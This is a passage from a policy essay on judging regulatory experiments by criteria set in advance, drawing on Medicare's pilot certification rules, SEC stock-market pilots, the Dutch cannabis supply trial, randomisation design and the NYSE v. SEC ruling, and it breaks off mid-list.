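Medical researchers deal with this problem through pre-registration. Before a trial begins, they publish the outcome they will measure and how they will analyse it, so that they can't choose a more flattering outcome later. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of heart-disease treatments and preventives funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things about the trials also changed over those years, but we would expect such a drop if researchers had previously been choosing among outcomes.

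The same freedom exists at each step of judging a rule. If illness does not fall, the hygiene rule's supporters can say that its real aim was to inform customers. If the council collects ten unrelated indicators and a useless rule has a 5% chance of passing on each, the rule has about a 40% chance of passing on at least one.

The choice of baseline can also change the result. Suppose the pass rate was 55%, 63% and 60% in the three years before the rule, and 72% at the end of the trial. The improvement is 17 points from the first year, 9 from the second and 12 from the third, so whether the rule meets a 10-point threshold depends on the baseline year. Councils also tend to act after a bad year, when the rate would probably have recovered anyway. An average of several years, chosen in advance, reduces both problems.

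Moving the threshold is even easier, since someone who knows the result is 9 can always argue that 8 would have been a reasonable threshold. Without a decision rule, even if everyone agrees that the trial failed, supporters will propose a stricter version and opponents will propose repeal.

The analogy with medicine is limited because a trial protocol constrains the people who analyse the data, but legislators can still ignore an analysis that followed its protocol. Setting the criteria in advance lets others see when they do.

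### One result, four verdicts

Suppose reviewers estimate that the hygiene rule raised the pass rate by 12 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 21. The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and it is wide because inspectors visited only some restaurants. The council's ordinance says only that the rule must "improve the pass rate by 10 points".

Suppose a rule's point estimate is 12, with an interval from 3 to 21, and the threshold is 10. The rule passes if the point estimate must exceed 10, but fails if the lower end of the interval must exceed 10. It passes if the lower end need only exceed zero. It also passes if the burden is on the rule's opponents, so that the rule ends only if the whole interval lies below 10.

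These tests have very different error rates. The table assumes intervals of equal width and normally distributed errors.

| What the rule needs in order to pass | Verdict here | Smallest estimate that passes | Chance of passing if the true gain is 12 | Chance of passing if the true gain is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate above 10 | Pass | 10 | 67% | 1.5% |
| Lower end above 10 | Fail | 19 | 6% | Almost 0 |
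| Lower end above 0 | Pass | 9 | 74% | 2.5% |
| Upper end above 10 | Pass | 1 | 99% | 41% |

The strictest test has a 94% chance of ending a rule that truly beats its target, and the most lenient has a 41% chance of keeping a useless one. These errors reduce the value of the three-year trial, which was worth +22 with a perfect review. Suppose that a good rule raises the indicator by 12 points and a bad one does nothing. The trial is then worth about +14 if the lower end of the interval must exceed 0, about +12 if the estimate must exceed 10, and about +4 if only the upper end must exceed 10. If the lower end must exceed 10, the trial is worth −4, which is worse than never running it.

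Requiring the interval's lower end to be above zero does best here only because the data are noisy. With a much larger sample, a rule that raised the pass rate by a single point would meet that test. A council could avoid this by also requiring an estimate of at least 10 points.

If the estimate stayed at 12, passing the strictest test would require an interval of less than 2 points either side, which would take about twenty times as many inspections. A test based on the lower end of the interval therefore needs a threshold well below the effect lawmakers hope for.

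The law has to specify which test applies, because the choice decides who bears the burden of proof. Where compliance is expensive and failure does little harm, lawmakers can reasonably require supporters to prove that the rule works. Where the rule guards against severe and irreversible harm, they may prefer to keep it unless opponents can show that it falls short. A sunset clause requires supporters to win a vote to keep the rule, but it doesn't specify how strong their evidence must be. A decision rule can also cover inconclusive results, for example by extending the trial once, for a fixed period, when the interval contains the threshold.

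### A preset test in American health care

Congress put a test of this kind into permanent law in 2010, when the Affordable Care Act created the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation. The center runs pilots, which it calls "models", of new ways to pay for and deliver care in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes.

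The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to evaluate every pilot and publish the results. Once testing has begun, the Secretary must end or modify a pilot unless he or she expects it to improve care without raising spending, to cut spending without harming care, or to do both. The Secretary may expand a pilot, including to the whole country, only if three conditions hold:

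- The Secretary expects the expansion to reduce spending without reducing quality, or to improve quality without increasing spending.
- The Chief Actuary of the agency that runs Medicare certifies that the expansion would not increase net programme spending.
- The Secretary determines that the expansion would not deny or limit anyone's coverage or benefits.

The Chief Actuary, rather than officials who may be attached to a pilot, forecasts its spending. Under the U.S. Code, the Chief Actuary must follow professional standards of actuarial independence and can be removed only for cause.

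Congress did not say how certain the actuary must be, so the agency's actuaries set the burden of proof themselves. According to *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, they certify a pilot if they estimate a 90 to 95% likelihood that expanding it would reduce federal spending. That resembles requiring the lower end of the interval, and not just the estimate, to clear the threshold.

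Few pilots have passed. Of the 70 the center had tested by January 2025, four had qualified for expansion. The 70 include 24 that were still running, two of them expanded versions of pilots that had already passed, so the pass rate is somewhat higher than 4 in 70. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, looked only at pilots from the center's first decade that had published evaluations. Of these 49, six had produced statistically significant savings and four had been certified (CBO 2023).

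| Certified pilot | What it tried | Savings during the test, as GAO reports them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer Accountable Care Organizations | Groups of providers shared in savings and losses | $384 million in the first two years | Medicare put some features into a permanent programme |
| Diabetes prevention | Coaching on diet and exercise | $2,650 per person in the first 15 months | Nationwide from 2018, with no evidence of savings since |
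| Ambulance authorisation | Prior approval for repeated non-emergency trips | $1 billion over five years | Now in every state |
| Home health payment | Pay adjusted for performance in nine states | $949 million from 2016 to 2020 | Nationwide from 2022 |

CBO had expected the center to reduce federal spending. The method it used in 2010 gives a net saving of $2.8 billion for 2011 to 2020, and in 2016 CBO still forecast savings of about $34 billion over the following ten years. In 2023 it found that the center had spent $7.9 billion running pilots in its first decade, and that the pilots had reduced spending on care by only $2.6 billion. The center had therefore raised net federal spending by $5.4 billion (the figures are rounded), or 0.1% of net spending on Medicare. The original forecast assumed that the center would keep finding pilots that saved money and expand them at a steady rate, but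 only one pilot won certification after 2018.

### What the test prevented and what it missed

The certified pilots saved $2.6 billion net over the decade, while the uncertified ones cost $8.0 billion. The certification requirement stopped officials from expanding the uncertified pilots nationwide. It also gave officials a reason to refuse providers who receive bonus payments under a pilot and so have an interest in making it permanent. CBO did not estimate what nationwide versions would have cost, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

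The test worked late for Primary Care First, a pilot begun in 2021 that changed how Medicare pays family doctors. According to Health IT Answers' *CMMI Model Reports and Findings*, the pilot did not reduce hospital admissions in its first two years and raised Medicare spending by about 1%. In March 2025 the government announced that it would end the pilot early, that December, to fit the center's legal mandate and protect taxpayers.

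The law contributed to such delays. It requires the Secretary to end or modify a failing pilot but sets no deadline for deciding, and a modified pilot can continue. CBO suggests that the center could save more by ending pilots sooner after a poor interim evaluation.

Congress also set no criterion for the center as a whole, so the pilots could lose money collectively even if each one complied with the law. Some of that loss was deliberate, because the law forbids the Secretary to require that a pilot's design be budget-neutral at the start. The savings from certified pilots also recur every year, and CBO projects that they will start to exceed the center's costs in about 2029. The $5.4 billion is therefore partly the cost of experimenting. But Congress never said how much it would pay for the knowledge gained from the pilots, or when it would judge whether the center had been worth it.

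The diabetes programme shows a gap in the expansion test, which does not provide for a second check once a pilot has gone national. An early evaluation showed savings and the actuary certified the programme in 2016, but a later evaluation found no significant effect on Medicare spending. By 2021 only 4,848 Medicare patients had taken part in the expanded version. Any test that picks the best results from dozens of pilots will favour some that were lucky, so lawmakers should expect a certified pilot to do somewhat worse afterwards.

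Congress wrote both quality and cost goals into the law, but cost, which was easier to measure, came to dominate. The law allows the Secretary to expand a pilot that improves care without raising spending, but the government has never expanded one mainly for that reason. The agency told GAO that the center had designed its early pilots chiefly to save money, and that evaluators had relied on insurance claims, which record the services patients received but reveal little about their experience.

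The test also could not correct for who took part. In January 2025, 22 of the 24 active pilots were voluntary, so providers could join where they expected to gain and leave when they began to lose. Among 18 finished pilots, the dropout rate for provider organisations ranged from zero to 78%. Voluntary participation makes it harder to find a fair comparison group, and the center has since begun making more pilots compulsory.

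Finally, a pass-or-fail test misses some of what people learn from a pilot. Two pilots with significant savings were never certified, but in 2023 Medicare adopted a feature of one of them, up-front payments to small and rural provider groups. Nine of the 24 pilots active in January 2025 were successors to earlier ones. CBO acknowledges that its estimate leaves out any savings in Medicare's permanent programmes that came from lessons learned in the pilots.

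### How firmly a criterion can bind

The Medicare test requires the Secretary to end or modify a pilot that fails, but only allows the Secretary to expand one that succeeds. Even the requirement is weak, because Congress barred courts from reviewing decisions to end or modify pilots. An administrator might ignore a published test for some time, though doing so would mean publishing the evidence against the decision.

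Legislators are harder to bind than administrators because a later statute can override any promise in an earlier one. But they can decide in advance what will happen if they do nothing. A conditional sunset ends a rule when a specified event occurs, such as an evaluator finding that the rule has missed its criteria, rather than on a fixed date.

| Arrangement | Criteria met | Criteria missed | Nobody evaluates |
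|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sunset clause | Ends unless renewed | Ends unless renewed | Ends unless renewed |
| Rule survives only after a positive review | Continues | Ends | Ends |
| Rule ends only after a negative review | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| Review clause with advisory criteria | Continues | Continues unless lawmakers act | Continues |

The last column matters most because reviews often come late or never. Joseph Aldy, an economist at Harvard, suggests in his 2014 study that agencies could include sunset provisions that take effect unless a later analysis reaches a positive result. Supporters would then have a strong reason to get the analysis done, but opponents could end the rule by withholding money or data from the reviewers. If the rule ends only after a negative review, opponents have reason to get the review done and supporters have reason to obstruct it. A law can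 limit both kinds of obstruction by funding the evaluation at the start and naming a fallback evaluator.

Conditional sunsets reduce legal certainty. Gangur's *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* sorts them by how people can find out that the condition has occurred. In formal clauses, a public authority declares it through an official source of law, typically a statute book or public register. Semi-formal clauses also depend on a public authority, but any transparently published information is enough. Non-formal clauses may depend on private actors and on information that is not public, and Gangur questions whether they are legal.

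Under this scheme, a rule that ends when the national statistics office publishes a certain figure would be semi-formal, and a firm might have to follow statistical releases to know which law applies. Lawmakers could make the clause formal by requiring a minister to publish a notice of the result, with the rule ending six months later. The minister should have no discretion over the notice, because that would move the decision from the legislature to the government.

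In a newspaper essay on AI policy, Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, calls for independent studies delivered to legislatures on a fixed schedule, with "automatic triggers for amendment when objectives are missed". Ending a rule automatically is simple, but amending it automatically requires lawmakers to write the replacement text in advance. For example, they could specify that a yearly duty would apply every two years if it missed its target.

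Frazier also argues in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that sunset clauses with clear criteria would reduce uncertainty for firms. He proposes that university researchers help legislatures draft objective criteria and then judge the results. His model bill, in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025), is closer to an experiment than most. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, but let a state apply for a waiver to try one out. The state law would have to expire within 18 months, and the state would have to collect data on its effects and publish reports. Frazier compares the arrangement to the oversight of clinical trials. But a state applying for a waiver would not have to say how large an improvement would justify renewal, which a drug company must normally settle before its trial starts.

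Most success criteria are advisory, when they exist at all. Aldy recommends that for selected major rules (those with an effect on the US economy of about $100 million or more a year), an agency should state how it will reassess the rule later, including the methods it intends to use. This would go in the preamble, the explanation published alongside the rule, and research teams from across government would help design the study. ACUS, which had commissioned his work, adopted a softer version in December 2014, saying that agencies "should consider" setting out measurable outcomes, a plan for gathering data, the assumptions behind their forecasts, a date for the reassessment and a role for the public. The ACUS recommendation contains no threshold or decision rule.

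Uptake was poor even for this modest list. Aldy found no plan for a later analysis in any of the recent major rules he reviewed. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014* found none in 22 high-priority proposals from that year.

In 2013 the US National Marine Fisheries Service replaced the sunset clause in its ship speed limits, which protect North Atlantic right whales from collisions, with an advisory commitment to review the limits' costs and benefits within five years. Its assessment is dated June 2020, about a year and a half late, and the limits stayed in force in the meantime. The delay did not harm the whales if the limits worked, but the agency no longer faced a deadline that would have forced it to find out whether they did.

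Reviews without preset criteria are also hard to interpret. Under President Obama, agencies completed more than a third of over 650 planned reviews, and more than 90% of the completed reviews led to rule changes. Frazier infers that legislatures probably get statutes wrong about as easily as agencies get rules wrong. The 90% figure is weak evidence for this, because agencies chose which rules to review and had good reason to pick those they already wanted to change. ACUS also records the complaint that such reviews lean towards weakening rules. With criteria set in advance, a review could show that a rule should be tightened as well as that it should be repealed.

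### Gaming, values and stale criteria

When people know that a number will decide whether a rule is kept, they will try to improve that number. Medicare pays some groups of providers a bonus if they keep spending below a target. As GAO notes, a group can beat its target by dropping practices with sicker patients, which lowers its spending without making anyone's care more efficient. CBO gives much more weight to studies that compare a group's patients with similar patients elsewhere, because a group can beat its target and still cost Medicare money.

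A partial remedy is therefore to judge the rule by a different number from the one that affects firms' income. Officials can also collect the main indicator themselves instead of relying on firms' reports, and track a few secondary indicators to check that the main one still measures what it used to. In the restaurant example, a rising pass rate while hospital admissions for food poisoning stay steady would be a sign that it no longer does. These steps make gaming harder but do not end it, particularly where a few large firms supply most of the data.

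Agencies can also game success criteria by setting targets that are easy to meet. In 2025 the Medicare innovation center adopted new performance measures, including the share of its quality measures that track outcomes. That share was 52%, and the target for 2026 was 53%. Another body should at least approve the threshold before it is used to judge an agency's own programme.

A deeper objection is that values cannot be reduced to thresholds. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, warns that a badly designed experiment can make lawmaking look objective when it is not, which helps politicians pursue the result they already wanted. She wants lawmakers to design experiments better rather than abandon them.

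Her warning is strongest where a value judgment is hidden behind a number. One council member may think ten points of improvement is worth the cost and another may not, and no statistician can settle that. But the council makes this judgment whether or not it writes down a threshold, and writing one down lets people argue about it before anyone knows whom it will favour. Lawmakers can also rule out some trade-offs entirely, as the Medicare law does by forbidding any expansion that limits coverage, however much money it would save.

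Some objectives, such as fairness or public trust, may be so hard to measure that any indicator would mislead. It is more honest to judge these by a reasoned report and an open vote than by a threshold. The neglect of quality in the Medicare pilots is a reason to state this in the law, because otherwise reviewers will come to focus on whatever they can count.

Criteria can also become outdated, especially when technology changes quickly. An indicator that made sense at the start of a three-year trial may measure an obsolete practice by the end. Reviewers will then judge the rule by the wrong test unless someone can change the indicator, but letting anyone change it at any time removes the advantage of setting it in advance.

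The law can set out a published procedure for changing criteria before anyone sees the data. It can name who may propose a change, require that person to publish the reasons, and apply the change only to reporting periods that have not yet begun. Changes should be limited to future periods because data on a rule usually arrive continuously, so there may be no point in the middle of a trial when nobody has seen any results. Reviewers should keep reporting the original indicator beside the new one wherever they can still measure it, so that legislators can see whether the change altered the verdict.

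## How a rule can be tested: comparison groups, timing and legal limits

Suppose the hygiene rule meets its criterion, and the share of restaurants that pass an unannounced inspection rises from 60% to 72%. The rule may still have done nothing, because a food scare could have made cooks more careful, or a recession could have closed the worst kitchens. To find out what the rule did, the council has to estimate what the pass rate would have been without it. This usually requires a comparison group of restaurants or places that the rule does not apply to.

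### Four designs

The strongest design is random assignment, in which officials decide by lot who must follow the rule. If the council picks half its restaurants at random and makes only those display their grades, the two groups will tend to be alike in every other way, including ways nobody has measured. Larger groups will tend to be more alike.

Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, explain randomization through an example from the statistician Ronald Fisher. A woman claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. The random order makes that calculation valid even if the cups differ in other ways, which Fisher thought was unavoidable.

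Random assignment needs large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 60% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the council needs about 350 restaurants in each group. To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, it needs about 1,470 in each. Tests of this size are impossible when a rule applies to only a handful of firms, as with frontier AI.

The council must also decide whether to assign individual restaurants or larger units. Owners without a grade on the door might clean up because their neighbours have one, and the comparison would then understate the effect. Abramowicz and colleagues advise using the smallest unit that keeps contact between the two groups to a minimum, which here might be a whole district. Restaurants in one district resemble each other, so each adds less information and the council needs a larger sample. With 40 restaurants in each district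 and a correlation of 0.05 between them, it needs 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95 times as many restaurants as it would if it assigned them individually. Each group would then need about 1,040 restaurants, or 26 districts.

Some problems survive a perfect lottery:

- People who know they are in a test may behave differently because of it. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after lighting experiments at a factory near Chicago.
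- Some participants switch groups. In a trial of class sizes, parents persuaded schools to move their children into the smaller classes. Statisticians deal with this by counting everyone in the group the lottery gave them, then scaling up. If 80% of the chosen restaurants display grades, none of the others do, and the gap in pass rates is 8 points, the estimated effect of displaying a grade is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points.
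- A small test may not reproduce a general rule. If the government let a random 1% of adults work below the minimum wage, few employers would change how they hire.

Staggered introduction is the next strongest design. The council applies the rule to a third of its districts each year, and the districts still waiting serve as the comparison group. Mexico did this when it began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. Payments began in 320 villages in 1998 and in another 186, chosen by lot to wait, about a year and a half later. The design rules out events that affect all districts in the same year as explanations for a difference between them, and a random order also rules out earlier differences between districts. It is easier to defend than a plain lottery because everyone ends up under the same rule. However, it can't measure long-term effects, because no comparison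 group remains once the rule applies everywhere. Restaurants that know their turn is coming may also prepare early, which hides part of the effect.

If the council can't divide its territory, it can compare the whole city with a similar one. Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 72% in the city with the rule, and from 58% to 65% in the matched city. The difference between the two rises is 5 points, less than half of the apparent gain. This comparison rules out national trends and any constant difference between the cities as explanations. It doesn't rule out another change that happened in only one city, or the possibility that the cities were already moving apart. Several years of earlier data can show whether they were. The council should name the matched city in advance, since someone who has seen the results could pick a city that gives the answer they want.

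The weakest design compares one city before and after the rule. Lasting differences between places can't distort the comparison, but it mixes the effect of the rule with the effects of anything else that changed over the same period. The result can still be convincing if the effect is large and sudden. A pass rate that stayed between 59% and 61% for ten years and then jumped to 72% in the month the rule began is much better evidence than two readings a year apart.

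Governments often fail to meet even the weaker standards. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed two decades of French legal experiments. As Ranchordás reports, it found contradictory objectives, badly built samples, and measures that authorities extended to everyone before the evaluation was complete. Some experiments served only to support decisions that the authorities had already made.

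### The short-selling pilot

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. In 1938 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, began restricting the prices at which short sellers could sell. Under its "tick test", they could sell only above the last price, or at the last price if the most recent change had been upward. The test was meant to stop short sellers from driving a falling market down further. In 1976 the SEC proposed suspending it for some or all stocks, but withdrew the proposal in 1980 after opposition from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and others.

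It tried again in July 2004, with a pilot under Regulation SHO. Staff took the Russell 3000, an index of large and medium-sized American companies, and sorted it by exchange and then by trading volume. They picked every third company, starting with the second, and no company could volunteer or refuse. *Regulation of short selling* (Bar-Yam, Harmon and colleagues, 2010) puts the number of chosen stocks at 943. These became exempt from the tick test and from a similar restriction on Nasdaq, while the rest of the index kept the restrictions and served as the comparison group. Selection was not strictly random, but a company's exact place in the ranking was close enough to chance, and the two groups were statistically similar before the pilot.

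Staff economists published their results in the SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007). They compared the two groups over the first six months, from May 2005:

| What the staff measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Short selling as a share of trading | Lower under the restrictions |
| Total shares sold short and not yet bought back | No significant difference |
| Shares on offer at the best quoted prices | More under the restrictions |
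| Volatility within the day | Some evidence that the restrictions reduced it |
| Daily volatility | No effect on average |
| Prices on the first day, for exchange-listed stocks | Restricted stocks did better by 0.24 percentage points |
| Sharp falls in price that soon reversed, a possible sign of manipulation | No more common, relative to sharp rises that reversed, in exempt stocks |

The first-day gap suggests that the restrictions had kept prices slightly too high. The economists found no evidence for the main fear, that short sellers would push prices down artificially. Exempt stocks had more frequent brief reversals over five minutes, but upward and downward reversals increased similarly, which suggests ordinary volatility.

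The exchanges and the securities dealers' association published data on short sales every month. The SEC encouraged outside researchers to study the pilot, and four teams sent it completed studies. At a public roundtable in September 2006, nine of the 12 outside experts explicitly supported removing the restrictions; according to the SEC (2006), the other three gave no direct opinion. The commission proposed repeal that December and received 27 comment letters, most of them in favour. The SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007) abolished the tick test from July 2007 and barred exchanges from adopting their own.

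The NYSE supported repeal but pointed out that no unusually rapid and large market fall had happened during the pilot, so nobody could measure the effect of unrestricted short selling in one. Another commenter asked for a "circuit breaker" that would limit short selling after a 10% fall. The SEC repealed the restrictions without adding a circuit breaker. The financial crisis followed within months, and the SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO* (2010) brought back a price restriction that applies to a stock only after it has fallen sharply in a day.

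The pilot produced good evidence about ordinary markets, and the return of a restriction does not show that it was wrong. Nobody has shown that repeal caused the crash. But a comparison group can't show how a rule performs in conditions that never occur during the test. This is especially a problem for rules against rare disasters, and a larger sample does not solve it. The SEC had also listed the options it would consider after the pilot without setting a threshold for choosing among them, so supporters of the old rule could accept every finding and still argue for keeping it.

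### The Tick Size Pilot

The second SEC test grew out of the JOBS Act, a 2012 law in which Congress directed the SEC to study how the tick size affected the number of companies going public. The tick size is the step in which stock prices move, and in America it had been one cent since 2001. Some legislators thought that a wider tick would make it more profitable to trade the shares of small companies, so that dealers would take more interest in them and more companies would go public. The SEC ordered the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator to draw up a pilot, approved their plan in 2015 and started the test in October 2016.

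The pilot covered companies worth $3 billion or less, with a share price of at least $2 and average daily trading of one million shares or less. About 1,200 stocks went into three test groups of roughly 400, and the remaining eligible stocks formed the comparison group.

| Group | Rule during the pilot |
|---|---|
| Test group 1 | Prices quoted in steps of five cents, but trades still possible at one-cent steps |
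| Test group 2 | Quotes and most trades in steps of five cents |
| Test group 3 | As in group 2, and a venue generally could not match the best quoted price unless it was displaying that price itself |
| Comparison group | One-cent steps, as before |

Each group faced the previous group's restrictions plus one more, so researchers could tell which restriction caused which effect. Regulation SHO had only one exempt group, so it could not separate the effects of the individual parts of a package.

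In the test groups, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, and more shares were available at the best prices. The wider gap made small trades more expensive for many investors. The finance researchers Rui Albuquerque, Shiyun Song and Chen Yao later estimated that share prices fell by roughly 2 to 3% for test stocks whose gaps had been narrow, whereas a company planning to go public would want prices to rise.

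The exchanges and the self-regulator delivered their joint assessment in July 2018, less than three months before the pilot was due to end. The SEC let it lapse on 28 September 2018, and prices went back to one-cent steps. In 2024 the SEC moved in the opposite direction from the pilot and adopted half-cent steps for many heavily traded stocks.

The expiry date worked well for this pilot, because the evidence did not strongly support renewal and the test could end without a vote. But the pilot did not directly answer the question in the statute. Its groups included only companies that were already public, not private companies deciding whether to list. Researchers could measure trading costs and share prices, but had to infer the effect on new listings.

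### The Dutch cannabis experiment

Dutch coffeeshops may sell small amounts of cannabis without being prosecuted, but growing and supplying it remain crimes, so the shops have had to buy from criminals. A law in force since July 2020 allows a trial in which licensed growers supply coffeeshops in selected municipalities. The government wants to learn whether a legal supply chain can work and how it affects crime, public order and health.

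Ten municipalities take part: Almere, Arnhem, Breda, Groningen, Heerlen, Maastricht, Nijmegen, Tilburg, Voorne aan Zee and Zaanstad. Researchers compare them with municipalities where coffeeshops still buy from illegal suppliers. The government chose the ten from the municipalities that applied, so the design is matched. Every coffeeshop in a participating municipality has to join, which is one reason Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht stayed out.

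The trial started slowly because growers struggled to find sites and bank accounts. Legal sales began in Breda and Tilburg in December 2023, and shops in the other municipalities could sell legal cannabis alongside illegal cannabis from June 2024. The main phase began on 7 April 2025, when participating shops had to stop selling illegal cannabis, apart from a temporary exception for hash, because growers could not yet supply enough of it. This phase lasts four years, and the government can extend it by up to a year and a half. On that timetable, the trial was 20 months into its main phase in December 2026, too early to judge its effects on crime or health.

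All coffeeshops in a participating town must take part, so a town can't bias the results by entering only its best-run shops. Bias between towns remains, because mayors who volunteer may have better relations with their coffeeshops, or a worse problem with illegal growers, than mayors who don't. Customers who dislike the legal product can also drive to the next town or buy from a street dealer. For effects on crime, the number of independent observations is closer to ten than to the number of shops or customers. The trial should show clearly whether legal supply is workable, but its estimates of the effect on organised crime will be much less certain.

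### How long a test must last

A test needs time for four things besides observation. People must prepare to comply, the effects must settle, analysts must study the data, and lawmakers must act before the rule expires. Observation gets what is left:

observation = total time − (preparation + settling + analysis + law-making)

The SEC's short-selling pilot shows how little time can be left to test a rule. It was due to start in January 2005, but the commission moved the date to May to give firms time to change their computer systems.

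| Stage | Dates | Months, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation after the SEC ordered the pilot | July 2004 to May 2005 | 9 |
| Trading covered by the staff's main analysis | May to October 2005 | 6 |
| Completing the analysis and drafting the report | November 2005 to September 2006 | 10 |
| From draft report to proposed repeal | September to December 2006 | 3 |
| Comments and final decision | December 2006 to July 2007 | 7 |
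| Total | | 35 |

The main analysis used data from only six of the 35 months. Traders adapt quickly, so the settling time was short, but some outside researchers still excluded the weeks around the start.

The SEC first set the pilot to end in December 2005. When it delayed the start, it moved the end to April 2006, still more than four months before the draft report was ready. The SEC's *Order Extending Term of Short Sale Pilot* (2006) extended the pilot to August 2007 so that staff could finish the work and firms would not have to change their systems back in the meantime. Repeal took effect about a month before the new end date.

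If a statute had set the rule to expire three years after adoption, the same test would have finished with a month to spare, and only because five commissioners could change the rule by their own vote. If the decision had belonged to Congress and had taken 12 months instead of ten, the rule would have expired first. With a full year of observation and the other stages unchanged, the test would have taken 41 months.

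Drafters can recover some of this time by counting the term from the day the rule first binds anyone, as the Dutch law does for its main phase. That phase began almost five years after the law took effect, so a four-year term counted from entry into force would have expired before the phase started. Officials can also measure the baseline while firms prepare, and start the analysis while data are still coming in. Drafters can allow a single extension, only to finish the analysis, which guards against delay but can't easily turn into permanent renewal.

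Abramowicz and colleagues recommend the shortest test that gives a reasonably representative estimate, because a longer one prolongs unequal treatment and the harm from a bad rule. They would also stop early if interim results were clear, as researchers did in African trials of circumcision against HIV. Another option is to move more participants gradually towards the version that is doing better. But some effects take years to appear. Critics of experiments that varied electricity prices by time of day argued that a longer test would have given households time to buy appliances that use power when it is cheap.

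### Equal treatment and proportionality

The Swiss speed-limit ruling is one of several that accept unequal treatment in a test. In 1993 the French Constitutional Council held that experiments are compatible with equality if the law precisely defines their nature, their scope, the cases in which authorities may run them, and the evaluation that will lead to keeping, changing or abandoning them. In an EU case about an emissions trading scheme that covered steel plants but not competing industries, Miguel Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the EU's top court, wrote that some difference in treatment is inherent in any experiment.

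When an experiment applies a rule to some people and not others, American courts ask whether the difference in treatment has a rational basis, a much easier test to pass than the one they apply to discrimination by race. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), Judge Henry Friendly rejected a challenge to a New York welfare experiment. He wrote that equal protection does not force a state to choose between doing nothing and acting everywhere at once.

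These rulings protect well-defined tests, but some tests are not well defined. Ranchordás reports that the French financial regulator has criticised regulatory sandboxes for creating three classes of firm: established companies under the full rules, newcomers admitted under lighter rules, and newcomers that offer similar products but were turned away. A lottery among eligible applicants would at least remove the regulator's discretion over which of them to admit.

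Proportionality limits the burden of a test to what its purpose requires. A test can be too small to justify its burden, although lawmakers tend to read proportionality as a reason to keep tests small. If the council assigns only 100 restaurants to each group, it has roughly a one in three chance of detecting a ten-point rise in the pass rate, so it would probably learn nothing from the burden it places on owners. Officials should therefore use the smallest sample that can reliably detect the expected effect, and publish the calculation before they begin.

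### Statutory authority: NYSE v. SEC

An agency also needs legal power to run the test. The leading American case concerns stock exchange fees. Most exchanges charge one side of a trade and pay a rebate to the other. Critics say the rebates tempt brokers to send customers' orders where the brokers earn most, and defenders say they lead to better prices. The SEC had capped the fee at $0.0030 a share since 2005.

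In December 2018 the SEC adopted a pilot, Rule 610T, to settle the argument with data. It would have randomly assigned 1,460 stocks to two groups, one with a fee cap of $0.0010 and the other with no rebates. All other stocks would have been the comparison group. The pilot would have ended after one year unless the SEC continued it for a second, with six months of measurement before and after. It was better planned as research than most of the experiments in this section. The exchanges sued, partly because the limits applied to them and not to the private trading venues that compete with them.

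The federal appeals court in Washington struck the pilot down. The reasoning in the D.C. Circuit's *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020) has four steps:

1. A general power to make rules does not authorise every rule. The agency must show that Congress gave it power for this one.
2. The governing statute allows rules that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry it out, and forbids unnecessary burdens on competition. The SEC had argued that collecting data was appropriate, but had not found that the fee limits themselves were.
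3. A rule must normally address a problem that the agency has identified. The SEC took no side in the dispute over rebates, proposed no permanent rule and could not say whether it would ever use the data.
4. No other authority filled the gap. The court had upheld a two-year trial of a telegram service in 1970, but in that case the agency was testing a feasible solution to a known problem. The Tick Size Pilot, as the exchanges pointed out, followed from an instruction by Congress.

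The SEC replied that it could not be expected to predict the effects of a test designed to discover them. The court answered that the pilot would impose major costs whatever its purpose, and that allowing agencies to regulate in this way without authority from Congress would have extraordinary consequences. The court did not decide whether the SEC's reasoning was also flawed.

If an agency can impose costly rules on some firms just to see what happens, the limits on its power mean little. But if it must first declare that a problem exists and propose a solution, it has to take a position before it has the evidence, which makes it harder to believe that it will judge the results neutrally.

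The majority objected to a test with no regulatory plan behind it, and said that the SEC's right to run "experimental initiatives" was not the issue. According to Sherry (2020), one judge went further in a separate opinion, saying that the SEC can run experimental pilots even without specific permission from Congress, though it should have done more to explain the problem and how the rule would help. According to Ranchordás, a European regulator also needs no explicit statutory authority for an experiment if it already has the power to apply a law in different ways. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes does not weaken the ruling, because the D.C. Circuit had given the SEC no deference.

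In 2024 the SEC adopted a permanent cap of $0.0010 for all the stocks concerned, the same cap it had wanted to test on 730 of them. The exchanges sued again and lost. Law360, a legal news service, reports that the court found broad, discretionary authority for the rule in the same two sections of the statute. The SEC could therefore impose the cap on all the stocks once it had concluded that the cap was needed, but the court had not let it impose the cap on a random sample to find out whether it was needed.

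A legislature that wants agencies to run tests can avoid the problem by writing the authority into the statute. To answer the court's objections, the statute should:

- name the problem and the rule, or range of rules, that the agency may try;
- state that producing evidence for a later decision is one of the purposes of the law, so that a burden imposed in order to learn can count as necessary;
- allow the agency to apply the rule to some firms and not others, and to choose them by lot;
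- set a maximum duration and sample, and the harm at which the agency must stop;
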